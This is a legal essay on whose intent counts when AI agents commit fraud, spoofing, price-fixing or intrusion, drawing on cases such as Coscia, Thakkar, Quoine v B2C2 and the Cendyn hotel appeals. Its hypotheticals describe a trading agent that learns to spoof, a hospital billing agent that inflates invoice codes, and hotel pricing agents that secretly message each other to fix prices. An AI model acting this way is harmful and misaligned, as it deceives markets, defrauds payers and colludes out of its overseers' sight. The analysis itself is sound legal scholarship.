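# Fraud, market abuse and other intent-based offenses when an AI agent acts

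## What intent means in law, and what changes when software acts

Intent-based offenses, such as fraud, market manipulation, criminal price-fixing and computer intrusion, require a particular state of mind. A false statement to an investor is fraud if the speaker meant to deceive, but may otherwise be an honest mistake. Prosecutors must prove the guilty state of mind that a crime requires, called *mens rea*, as well as the harmful act.

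An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and takes its own steps toward it, such as sending messages, placing orders or running code. Suppose an agent deceives a customer or manipulates a market, and nobody asked it to. The victim loses as much as if a person had done it, but no person may have had the state of mind that makes the act an offense. The term "intent gap" refers to cases where an AI agent causes harm that would be an offense if a person had caused it with intent, but no person had that intent.

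### The guilty act and the guilty mind

Punishment carries blame, and people blame choices more readily than accidents. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette, a scrap iron collector, was deer hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan when he found rusting heaps of practice-bomb casings. He hauled away three tons of them in daylight and made $84. He told investigators that he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge would not let the jury consider this, because he held that the taking itself proved intent, and the jury convicted Morissette.

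The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that crime generally requires "an evil-meaning mind with an evil-doing hand". His opinion traces the idea to a belief in free will, under which the law treats a normal adult as able to choose between good and evil and punishes the bad choice.

Jackson also described exceptions. From the nineteenth century onward, legislators responded to factories, fast traffic and mass-produced food by creating strict liability offenses, such as selling adulterated milk. These require no proof of any fault or state of mind. Jackson thought strict liability tolerable partly because the penalties were usually small, conviction did little damage to a reputation, and the accused could normally have prevented the harm with reasonable care. Some market abuse rules also require no intent, but most of the serious offenses discussed here do.

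### Four ranked states of mind

American lawyers usually start from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafted in 1962. It has four levels of culpability. A plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) lists them in descending order of blame, and the U.S. Supreme Court justices who joined it used drivers to illustrate the top three:

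- A person acts purposely when causing the result is his conscious object. A driver steers straight at a neighbor he hates, wanting to hit him.
- A person acts knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not he wants it. A getaway driver would prefer a clear road, but he sees a pedestrian in front of him and keeps going.
- A person acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A motorist speeds through a crowded area, though the chance of hitting anyone may be well below half.
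- A person acts negligently when he should be aware of such a risk and is not. To add a driver of the same kind: someone reverses past a school gate without it crossing his mind that children might be behind the car.

Awareness of a risk separates recklessness from negligence. The distinction matters a great deal for AI agents, because a firm whose staff never considered that their software might cheat can be negligent at most.

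Under the Code, proof of a higher level also proves the lower ones, and recklessness is enough where a statute names no level. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counted twenty-five states with culpability provisions that the Code influenced. Federal statutes follow no single scheme, and even the meaning of "intentionally" varies. In the Code it means only "purposely". The Third Circuit's *Mental States* (2021), a set of model jury instructions that guides federal trial judges in that appeals court's region, also lets jurors find intent where the defendant knew that a result was practically certain. The getaway driver therefore hit the pedestrian intentionally under the Third Circuit's definition but not under the Code's.

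Common-law courts used an older vocabulary that divided crimes into "general intent" and "specific intent" crimes. Specific intent usually meant a further aim beyond the act itself, as when a burglar enters a building in order to steal. *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) endorses the criticism that both terms are vague and confusing. The Code dropped them, and the Third Circuit warns judges against using "specific intent" because it can mislead jurors. Lawyers still use the phrase, particularly for aiding and abetting and for conspiracy. The idea of a further aim also matters for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they execute, so that others misread the market.

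### Scienter and wilful blindness

In fraud and securities law, the required state of mind is called scienter. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), concerned auditors who had failed to notice a fraud. Leston Nay, president of a small Chicago brokerage, took customers' money for high-yield "escrow" accounts that did not exist. The scheme ran from 1942 to 1966 and came to light through the note he left when he killed himself in 1968. The customers sued his auditors, Ernst & Ernst, arguing that a proper audit would have uncovered Nay's rule that nobody else could open his mail, which would have led investigators to the fraud. They accused the auditors only of "inexcusable negligence", not of dishonesty.

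A private suit under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, requires scienter, which the U.S. Supreme Court defined in 1976 as "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Court applied the same requirement to suits under the rule by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

A footnote in *Hochfelder* left open whether recklessness might sometimes be enough. In 2007, the Supreme Court noted in *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* that every federal appeals court to consider the question had accepted recklessness, though the courts disagreed about how much of it a plaintiff must show. The careless auditors' position is close to that of a firm that supervises an AI agent badly, except that the auditors' case involved a person, Nay, who plainly intended the fraud.

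Wilful blindness covers people who deliberately avoid learning a fact. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a company called Pentalpha had copied a deep fryer sold by its rival SEB, choosing an overseas model, which would normally carry no U.S. patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the product was a copy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. It rejected the lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, because a person can be indifferent without making any effort to stay ignorant.

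According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never before *Global-Tech* held that wilful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling potentially reaches every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false, and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. The *Model Penal Code* allows for such a person, treating awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless he actually believes the fact does not exist. The Code does not require deliberate avoidance, so a manager who strongly suspects misconduct and does nothing may "know" of it under the Code but escape the *Global-Tech* test.

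### What particular offenses require

Congress defined spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". A neighboring ban on disrupting a market's closing period requires only "intentional or reckless disregard". Because Congress included recklessness in that ban but not in the spoofing ban, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates U.S. futures markets, interpreted spoofing in 2013 as requiring some degree of intent beyond recklessness.

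In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a price-fixing case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that intent is an element of a criminal antitrust offense and that the jury must find it from the evidence. The trial judge's instruction had effectively required jurors to presume wrongful intent once prosecutors proved an effect on prices. The Court also held that prosecutors need not always prove purpose, because acting with knowledge of the probable consequences can be enough when the anticompetitive effects follow.

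| Offense | State of mind | Is recklessness enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343) | Intent to defraud | Not by itself, though some courts infer the intent from reckless indifference to the truth |
| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Scienter; a criminal conviction also needs wilfulness | Yes in civil cases, in the appeal courts |
| Spoofing (Commodity Exchange Act) | Intent, when placing an order, to cancel it before execution | No, on the CFTC's interpretation |
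| Criminal price-fixing (Sherman Act) | Intent, which knowledge of probable effects can establish, plus an agreement between competitors | No |
| Unauthorized access (Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) | Intentional access without authorization, or beyond it | Not for the access; under one provision, yes for damage that follows |

The last row acquired practical importance with the intrusions by AI agents in 2026.

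### Courts have never been able to read minds

Jurors almost always infer intent because, in the words of the Third Circuit's model instruction, "one cannot read another person's mind". They may consider what a defendant said, did and failed to do. They may also conclude that he intended the natural and probable consequences of acts he knowingly committed, though the judge must not tell them they have to.

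Prosecutors can prove a person's intent even though human decision processes are opaque. If a trader always cancels his large orders within a second of his small order on the other side being filled, a jury can infer his intent from that pattern. This weakens one argument in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025), which suggests that scienter would be hard or even impossible to prove with AI agents partly because an agent's decision process is a "black box".

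A human trader's order log is evidence of what that trader intended. An AI agent's log may show just as clearly what its strategy was for, but it is weak evidence of what the trader who switched it on intended. That trader knowingly did nothing more than give an instruction, so the jury would have to decide whether an ordinary person in his place would have realized that deceptive orders would follow. Peterson and Nolette have a stronger argument here. They argue that a corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, and that an AI system does not have intent in the conventional criminal-law sense.

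### A trading agent that learns to spoof

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent for trading futures. A trading firm deploys it, and one of the firm's traders tells it only to maximize profit.

Suppose a trading agent needs to sell 50 contracts while buyers are bidding $100.00. It offers them at $100.05 and places orders to buy 2,000 contracts at slightly under $100.00. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their bids, and somebody buys the 50 contracts at $100.05. The agent then cancels its buy orders. It learned this sequence by trial and error, in a simulated or live market. Sequences that earned money became more likely, and nothing in its goal counted against misleading anyone. Cancelling an order is lawful and common. The sequence is spoofing only if there was an intent to cancel the buy orders when they were placed.

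The developer wanted to sell software and had no particular market or trade in mind. It knew that the agent would try strategies nobody had programmed, and perhaps that these could include manipulation. To convict it of aiding a crime, prosecutors would have to show that it intended the crime to succeed. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practitioners, compares two prosecutions on this point. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ads site, rewrote prostitution ads to get them past moderation, and several executives pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. FedEx kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings but treated them like any other customer, and the Justice Department dropped its case four days into the trial. The department never explained why, so the FedEx case is weak authority. Still, a developer that tuned its agent to evade exchange surveillance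 would resemble Backpage, while one that sold the same general product to everybody would be more like FedEx. Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital assets, though he described the law as technology-neutral.

The trading firm that deployed the agent wanted returns. It gave the agent access to the market and held the order records, but anyone at the firm would have known of the cancellations only if they had read those records. Courts generally attribute employees' intent to a company under respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is responsible for what employees do within the scope of their work. If no employee intended to cancel the orders, there is no employee intent to attribute to the firm under that rule.

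The trader wanted profit, which is a motive. The Third Circuit's instructions distinguish motive from intent and note that the desire for financial gain leads some people to lawful acts and others to crimes. The trader's instruction shows only that he wanted to make money, unless he knew how the agent was making it.

That leaves the agent, the only participant that selected both the orders and the cancellations. However one describes its selection process, the *Model Penal Code* does not cover it, because under the Code a "person" is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" is a bodily movement.

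### Use, known risk and surprise

The same trades can leave the people involved in very different legal positions, depending on what they knew beforehand.

If the trader has seen the agent spoof and runs it for that reason, he has the purpose himself and the agent is his instrument, so there is no intent gap. According to Just Security, the involvement of AI leaves the legal analysis of such a user essentially unchanged.

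Suppose instead that he does not want spoofing but has been warned of it and carries on. This is recklessness if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable, and the outcome then depends on the offense. Recklessness can support a civil claim under Rule 10b-5 but not, on the CFTC's interpretation, a spoofing charge, and this difference is one source of the gap. Prosecutions over dangerous products and animals show how much awareness juries may want even where recklessness is enough. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto killed three people, although prosecutors argued that executives knew of the flaw in the fuel tank. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbor; she had ignored repeated warnings and about thirty earlier incidents.

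The gap is largest when nobody foresees the conduct. Peterson and Nolette describe a trading startup that tells its agent to obey securities law, unaware that the agent's training material contains a version of the U.S. Code from before Congress expressly banned spoofing in 2010. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a lot of it. In another example, a hospital's billing agent starts inflating the codes on government invoices to keep the hospital solvent. Each would be a felony carrying up to ten years in prison if a person did it with the required state of mind. But no human acted "knowingly" or "willfully" in either case. The people in charge were at most negligent, which is not enough for a conviction under these statutes.

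Both examples assume that the humans stay ignorant, which gets harder to believe as the conduct continues. If the exchange asked the startup about cancelled orders, the startup would be on notice, and anything the agent did afterward would be a known risk. Switching off the order log in response would come close to wilful blindness as *Global-Tech* defines it, though never having kept a usable log, only to save money, probably would not.

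## Court cases about trading and pricing software

Traders and retailers let software place orders and set prices long before anyone sold AI agents, so courts have had several chances to decide what a person intended when a program acted. The trading cases depend on what somebody meant the program's orders to do, while the pricing cases depend on whether competitors who relied on software had agreed on anything.

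### Coscia's decoy orders

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned two trading programs and ran them for about ten weeks in 2011. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one round of copper trading. The software offered five contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's price units), which was above the market. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750 to make demand appear to be rising, and the five contracts sold at 32755. It then reversed the process, bidding for five contracts at 32750 and placing orders to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. It bought the five contracts and cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. The software repeated the process tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made Coscia $1.4 million.

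A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the trial judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison. On appeal, nobody could seriously dispute that he had cancelled nearly all of the large orders, so the question on the spoofing count was whether he had intended to cancel them when he placed them. He argued that his orders were real and that anyone could have traded against them. He pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and argued that nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs.

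The design of Coscia's program was the best evidence against him. Jeremiah Park, who wrote it, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled a large order when a set time had passed, usually some milliseconds, when the small order had traded in full, or when part of the large order had traded. The last condition is the most damaging, since a trader who wants to buy does not normally withdraw his order because someone has started selling to him. The Seventh Circuit used this to distinguish Coscia's large orders, which were designed to avoid trading at all, from lawful automated orders such as stop-loss orders, which are designed to sell once the price reaches a chosen level.

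The trading records also supported a finding of intent. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. When regulators asked him in a deposition why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed." The Seventh Circuit held that the jury could easily find intent from the evidence as a whole, though no single item necessarily proved spoofing.

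The spoofing statute concerns intent at the moment of placing an order, but Coscia cannot have made a separate decision about each of 450,000 orders. He decided once, when he told Park what he wanted, and the software applied that decision every time. The Seventh Circuit described this as a present intent to always cancel the large orders. A rule written in advance could therefore provide the intent for orders that its owner never saw.

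The same court has since confirmed that prosecutors can charge spoofing as fraud. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports that in *United States v. Smith* (August 2025) the judges rejected an argument by three former JPMorgan traders that their spoof orders had not misrepresented an essential element of any bargain.

### The programmer who built to order

Prosecutors never charged Park, but they charged Jitesh Thakkar, the founder of Edge Financial Technologies. His company wrote trading software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader known for his part in the 2010 "flash crash". The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*, lists a February 2018 indictment on one count of conspiracy to commit spoofing and two counts of spoofing.

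Sarao had used the software to spoof the market in E-mini S&P 500 futures, so this case did involve someone with a guilty mind. The dispute was over whether Thakkar shared it. According to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial because prosecutors had produced no evidence of an agreement between the two men. On the remaining spoofing counts, the government argued that Thakkar had aided and abetted Sarao. Perkins Coie describes the central question as whether Thakkar knew that Sarao would use the software to spoof or otherwise manipulate the market.

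Thakkar's defense stressed how little he had to do with the trading. He had never met Sarao in person, and his company received $24,000 for the work, with no share of profits that ran into millions. Perkins Coie reports that, by Thakkar's account, Sarao had said only that he wanted his orders kept at the back of the book. On an exchange that fills orders at the same price in the order they arrive, the order at the back trades last. The request could therefore have made a programmer suspicious, but it could also have seemed like an ordinary client preference. The prosecution used the two men's emails as evidence, and BloombergQuint's *Spoofing Mistrial Shows the Limit of Dodd-Frank on Fake Trade Orders* treated them as showing that Thakkar understood how his client wanted the orders to behave.

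Ten of the twelve jurors favored acquittal, and the judge declared a mistrial. The government chose not to retry the case. FinanceFeeds' *Software developer accused of aiding spoofing scheme fails to secure summary judgment* reports that the court permanently dismissed the remaining counts, while the CFTC continued a civil case against the developer.

The deadlocked jury in Thakkar's case set no precedent, but the prosecution shows how much a developer may have to know about a client's plans to be convicted. Thakkar wrote a custom tool to one client's specification, and most of the jurors still would not convict him. A company that sells the same general-purpose trading agent to thousands of customers will usually know far less about what any of them plans.

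### Two programs make a contract overnight

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a civil dispute about cryptocurrency, contains the fullest judicial discussion of whose state of mind counts when software trades. Quoine ran an exchange and also did about 98% of the market-making on it, using software that continuously offered to buy and sell so that others always had someone to trade with. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update that software, which could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and fewer offers remained on Quoine's exchange. Six days later, the exchange's systems calculated that two customers who traded with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

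That price came from B2C2, another market-maker. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of B2C2's software, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether because the program needed a price to use when the order book was empty. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

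Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, this defense required B2C2 to have known of the mistake, or in some circumstances that it ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But no human at B2C2 knew that the trades were taking place. Low and Mik, two academics whom the judges quoted, wrote that if only knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the defense. They also saw a problem with relying on the programmer's earlier knowledge, because he would have to have foreseen a future mistake.

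The majority looked to the programmer anyway. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so the judges reasoned backward from the output to the person who had determined it. They asked whether Boonen had written the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and in order to profit from that. He did not need to foresee the particular accident, since "programmers are not expected to be prophets". The Singapore Court of Appeal also extended the relevant period beyond the programming, up to the moment of contract, so it would count if the programmer, or whoever was running the algorithm, learned of the problem in between and left the software running to take advantage of it.

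The trial judge found that Boonen thought trades at the fallback price were unlikely, never considered in detail how they might come about, and mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted those findings and held that Quoine had broken its contract, but overturned a separate finding of breach of trust.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, thought the majority had left out the most telling evidence, Boonen's reaction. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he immediately emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was happening. In his view, any such trader would have seen a gross error, and a court could then set the trades aside, provided that no third party would suffer. The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade without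 human review, and that it would be artificial to invent such a review afterward.

Mance's approach is attractive for undoing a windfall but much less useful as a model for criminal intent, because it attributes knowledge that nobody had. He compared his test with the criminal law on dishonesty, but explained that under that law a court first establishes what the defendant actually knew and then applies an objective standard to it.

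### Price-fixing by software

Criminal price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors as well as intent, so it is easy to prosecute when people make the agreement and software carries it out. In 2015, David Topkins, an executive at a company that sold posters on Amazon Marketplace, agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. He had agreed with rival sellers to fix the prices of certain posters and to use pricing algorithms to coordinate the changes, and he wrote the code that made his company's prices follow the agreement. The algorithm saved the conspirators the work of checking on each other but did not affect whether they had conspired.

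RealPage, which sells rent recommendations to landlords, presents a harder problem. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases*, the government's concern was that RealPage's algorithm used data from competing landlords to recommend rents to them. Landlords who never spoke to each other could therefore set rents using each other's private data. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The vendor is the hub and its contracts with customers are the spokes. The rim, which is the disputed element, would be an agreement among the customers.

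The Justice Department settled its civil claims against RealPage in November 2025. Daniel Glad summarized the terms in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech he gave as the department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement. RealPage may use only rental data that is at least twelve months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. It must also help the government with its continuing case against the landlords. The settlement changes how the product works but does not determine what any landlord intended, so it is weak evidence for or against criminal liability.

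### The same hotel software in two appeals courts

Guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City brought separate civil suits against casino hotels that used pricing software from one vendor, Cendyn. The Las Vegas hotels had adopted it one by one over a decade, Caesars in 2004 and others as late as 2014. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas guests' claims. The judges compared the vendor to a market-research firm that many hotels on the Strip might hire to learn what their customers prefer. They reasoned that getting information from the same source does not reduce a hotel's incentive to compete with its neighbors, and that a hotel could lawfully choose the software even if it knew its rivals used it, so long as the hotels had not agreed to use it. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court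 Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

Three guests of the Atlantic City hotels, however, won their appeal in the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, decided on July 29, 2026. The trial judge had dismissed their complaint because it "lacks a rim". By reversing, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim past this early stage, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* explains why the judges reversed. The guests alleged that the hotels continuously fed private prices and occupancy figures into the software and knew that their competitors used the same vendor. Room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell. Because a casino hotel earns money from guests on the gaming floor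 and should want its rooms full, raising rates as occupancy falls makes more sense if each hotel expected the others to keep their prices up too.

| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Guests did not allege that the vendor used one hotel's data to price another's rooms | Guests alleged that it did |
| Claim on appeal | Separate licenses together raised prices; the guests had dropped their claim of an agreement among hotels | Hotels agreed with each other through the software |
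| Hotels could override the software | So the licenses restrained nobody's pricing | No obstacle, as hotels allegedly accepted 90% of its prices |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) suggests that the two rulings may not conflict, because only the Atlantic City guests alleged pooling of private data. That seems right, and a direct conflict is even harder to find because the Las Vegas guests dropped their conspiracy claim. Both courts were also ruling only on allegations. The Atlantic City guests have not yet proved that the hotels agreed on anything, and the appeals court did not require them to explain how the software worked before they could obtain evidence about it from Cendyn. Meanwhile, California and New York have begun to restrict such algorithms by statute.

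Neither ruling requires the software to have intended anything. The Atlantic City claim depends on what hotel managers understood when they shared their data with the software and accepted the prices it returned. Managers who each bought a pricing agent independently, and shared no private data through it, would be much more like the Las Vegas hotels.

### "Intent travels with the human decision"

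A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered algorithmic pricing tools* dates Glad's speech to May 14, 2026, about eleven weeks before the Atlantic City reversal. Glad asked where intent lies when conspirators prompt a model that designs the pricing rule for them, or send an autonomous AI agent to coordinate with their co-conspirators' agents. He answered that "intent travels with the human decision" to contribute to such a system and depend on its output. On this view, intent depends on what a person knew and what he did with that knowledge, regardless of who wrote the code. Glad warned companies that "the model did it" would be no defense, and he noted that software leaves prosecutors a longer trail than a conversation does, because every query and change of settings is logged.

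Glad's point is sound for the cases he described, but not very new. A manager who uses an agent to reach an illegal agreement has the same intent as one who uses the telephone. Glad went further and suggested that an ordinary language model might become the hub of a conspiracy. He said most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so competitors who know this and enter confidential figures could be pooling them. This connection is much looser than the one in the Atlantic City case, where the software allegedly worked from current data. A model that is trained on a company's prices and reproduces some trace of them many months later may do little more than the RealPage settlement allows.

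His formula also assumes the human decision. Suppose two hotels buy different agents from different vendors and tell them to maximize revenue. The agents discover they can message each other through the hotels' booking systems and settle on a minimum price. Each hotel decided to rely on its own agent, but neither decided to contribute to a common system or knew that one existed. Glad said an illegal agreement requires a meeting of minds, and his example of autonomous agents starts with "a conspirator" who deploys one. He also said he was not previewing a charging theory.

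The closest scholarship he cited, Asil and Wollmann (2023), considered an AI tool that communicates with a competitor's human pricing manager, and concluded that criminal liability was probable. The department has known for some time about the scenario in which neither side involves a person. Steptoe's *DOJ Doubles Down on Algorithmic Collusion* reports that Roger Alford, another of the department's antitrust officials, warned that AI may soon allow algorithms to run cartels without any human involvement. Alford called for a strong stand against algorithmic collusion, but that does not settle whose intent a prosecutor would have to prove to a jury.

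### Strategies that nobody wrote

The courts in these cases ask what the person who wrote, commissioned or chose the program knew and wanted when doing so. Coscia had asked for decoy orders. Boonen had entered a price for innocent reasons. The hotel managers may or may not have understood that they were joining a scheme. The Singapore majority was willing to consider knowledge gained later as well, but it still required that a human being had gained it.

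Suppose that Park had built Coscia's program without the three cancellation rules or any other strategy, and that it learned by trial and error. Coscia switches it on in August. By September it places large orders and withdraws them as soon as anyone starts to trade against them. Researchers have observed learning algorithms develop this kind of behavior in simulated markets. The exchange's records could look the same as they did at Coscia's trial, including the 0.08% figure. But Park would have no request for a decoy to testify about, and the cancellation rule would have emerged only after he finished writing the software.

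Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that legal tests of intent assume that someone can trace conduct back to a person's reasons, which is often impossible with machine-learning systems. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argue that a self-learning trading algorithm might learn on its own to manipulate markets or collude, and that rules that depend on a human's state of mind would then be hard to enforce.

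Opacity is probably the smaller part of the problem, although both titles or subtitles mention the black box. Even a complete record of the agent's reasoning would show only the agent's strategy, not what Coscia intended in August. Better interpretability would help his prosecutors mainly if he had used it himself, because he would then have known what his agent was doing.

The reasoning in the Singapore case depends heavily on somebody having written the strategy. The judges defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input. They also described it as one that does just what its programmer told it to do and cannot develop its own responses. Both descriptions fit B2C2's software, but a machine learning model can fit the first and not the second. Once training has stopped, a model that runs without any random element gives the same output for the same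 input, yet no programmer chose those outputs. A lawyer could argue that such a model meets the Singapore Court of Appeal's definition, but the majority's reason for consulting the programmer would not apply.

The trial judge in that case had noticed the limit. He reasoned that whoever switches on a kitchen blender intends what it does at that moment, but that with trading software the relevant intention belongs to the person "responsible for causing it to work in the way it did". He took that person to be the programmer, and expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might "have a mind of its own". Kingsley Napley, a law firm that commented on the trial ruling, likewise thought the dispute would have been much harder if the computer had set its own price limits. With a learning agent, the developer's training method, the deployer's instructions and the market's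 responses would all have contributed to how it worked.

### Choosing the objective and ignoring the warnings

People still choose a learning agent's objective, the market it learns in and the limits on its orders, and they decide whether to read the alerts and whether to leave it running. A court could find intent in any of these choices.

The objective given to an AI agent can be as clear evidence of intent as a coded trading rule. If Coscia had rewarded an agent for moving the price and penalized it whenever a large order traded, the objective would have served the same purpose as his cancellation rule, and his programmer, Park, could have testified about it. An instruction only to maximize profit is much weaker evidence, because every trading firm gives its human traders the same instruction. Giving it to an agent that nobody has tested for manipulation may be careless, but carelessness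 is not enough to prove spoofing.

Warnings make a bigger difference, because a trader who reads one and carries on knows what further trading will involve. The Singapore Court of Appeal's extended period covers a person who learns of a problem and lets the algorithm run in order to exploit it, and Glad's emphasis on what people do with their knowledge leads to the same result. Prosecutors would then have a dated human decision to keep trading, but they would have no such decision for trades made before the warning, however much those trades had cost other people.

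In pricing, even a warning about what an agent is doing may not be enough to make its user liable. Suppose a hotel manager learns that his agent and a rival's have each found that neither gains by cutting prices, and he leaves his agent running. He knows about the high prices and welcomes them, but he has agreed to nothing. The Ninth Circuit restated the settled rule that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act merely by knowingly following each other's prices. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that the Act can cover such conduct. In his view, an unlawful agreement requires neither shared intent nor an exchange of private information, and courts can treat algorithmic coordination as a tacit agreement if a demonstrably inefficient mechanism makes it possible and a court could practicably remove that mechanism. If judges accepted this, they could apply the Act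 to the agent's pricing without finding that the manager intended to collude. A criminal charge would still require proof of his intent under *United States v. United States Gypsum*.

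## How a company is found to have intended something

Prosecutors who cannot convict a trader or a programmer may still want to charge the firm. A company can be a defendant in its own right, but it has no mind, so judges and legislators have had to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. American courts will count that of almost any employee, while English courts long accepted only that of the most senior people.

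### A railroad's secret rebates

The American rule that a corporation can be criminally liable based on its agents' intent goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Cent. R. R. v. United States* (1909). Congress had banned railroads from giving favored shippers secret discounts, and two of New York Central's traffic managers gave them to sugar shippers. The railroad objected that a fine would fall on innocent stockholders. The Court upheld the conviction and saw every reason to punish a corporation "because of the knowledge and intent of its agents".

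In that case, the statute itself told courts to treat an employee's act as the railroad's. Later courts applied the same approach to federal crimes generally, under the name respondeat superior, and Silver (2023), in *When Should the Master Answer?*, calls it the dominant way of holding companies criminally liable. Prosecutors must prove that:

1. an employee committed the offense, with the state of mind it requires;
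2. he was acting within the scope of his employment; and
3. he meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

The law then treats both the employee's act and his state of mind as the company's, even if he is quite junior or is disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's antitrust conviction because a purchasing agent at one hotel had threatened to stop buying from a supplier. His managers had told him not to do this, and he admitted acting out of personal anger.

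### What a bank's employees knew between them

Large companies divide up their work, so one employee may know half of something incriminating and a colleague the other half. In the First Circuit case *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a customer named James McDonough had handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. He did this 31 times in 1983 and 1984. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but the bank didn't report his. The jury acquitted McDonough and two head tellers but convicted the bank.

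The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. The bank objected that this would let jurors convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that a company cannot claim innocence on the ground that no single employee knew all the facts.

Jurors could not combine different employees' states of mind in the same way to find wilfulness. They had to find either that one employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". They heard evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller had chosen not to report one withdrawal because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees had guessed that he was a bookie, and staff had failed to ask whether his withdrawals were reportable.

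Flagrant indifference is about as close as American courts have come to finding a guilty mind in a company when none of its employees had one. But the First Circuit relied on earlier rulings about regulatory statutes, under which disregard for a legal duty can count as wilful, and courts have resisted inferring an intent to deceive by combining what different employees knew. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a securities fraud case, the Fifth Circuit looked to the state of mind of the officials who had made or approved the false statement. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected an instruction that let jurors combine different employees' innocent knowledge to find that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

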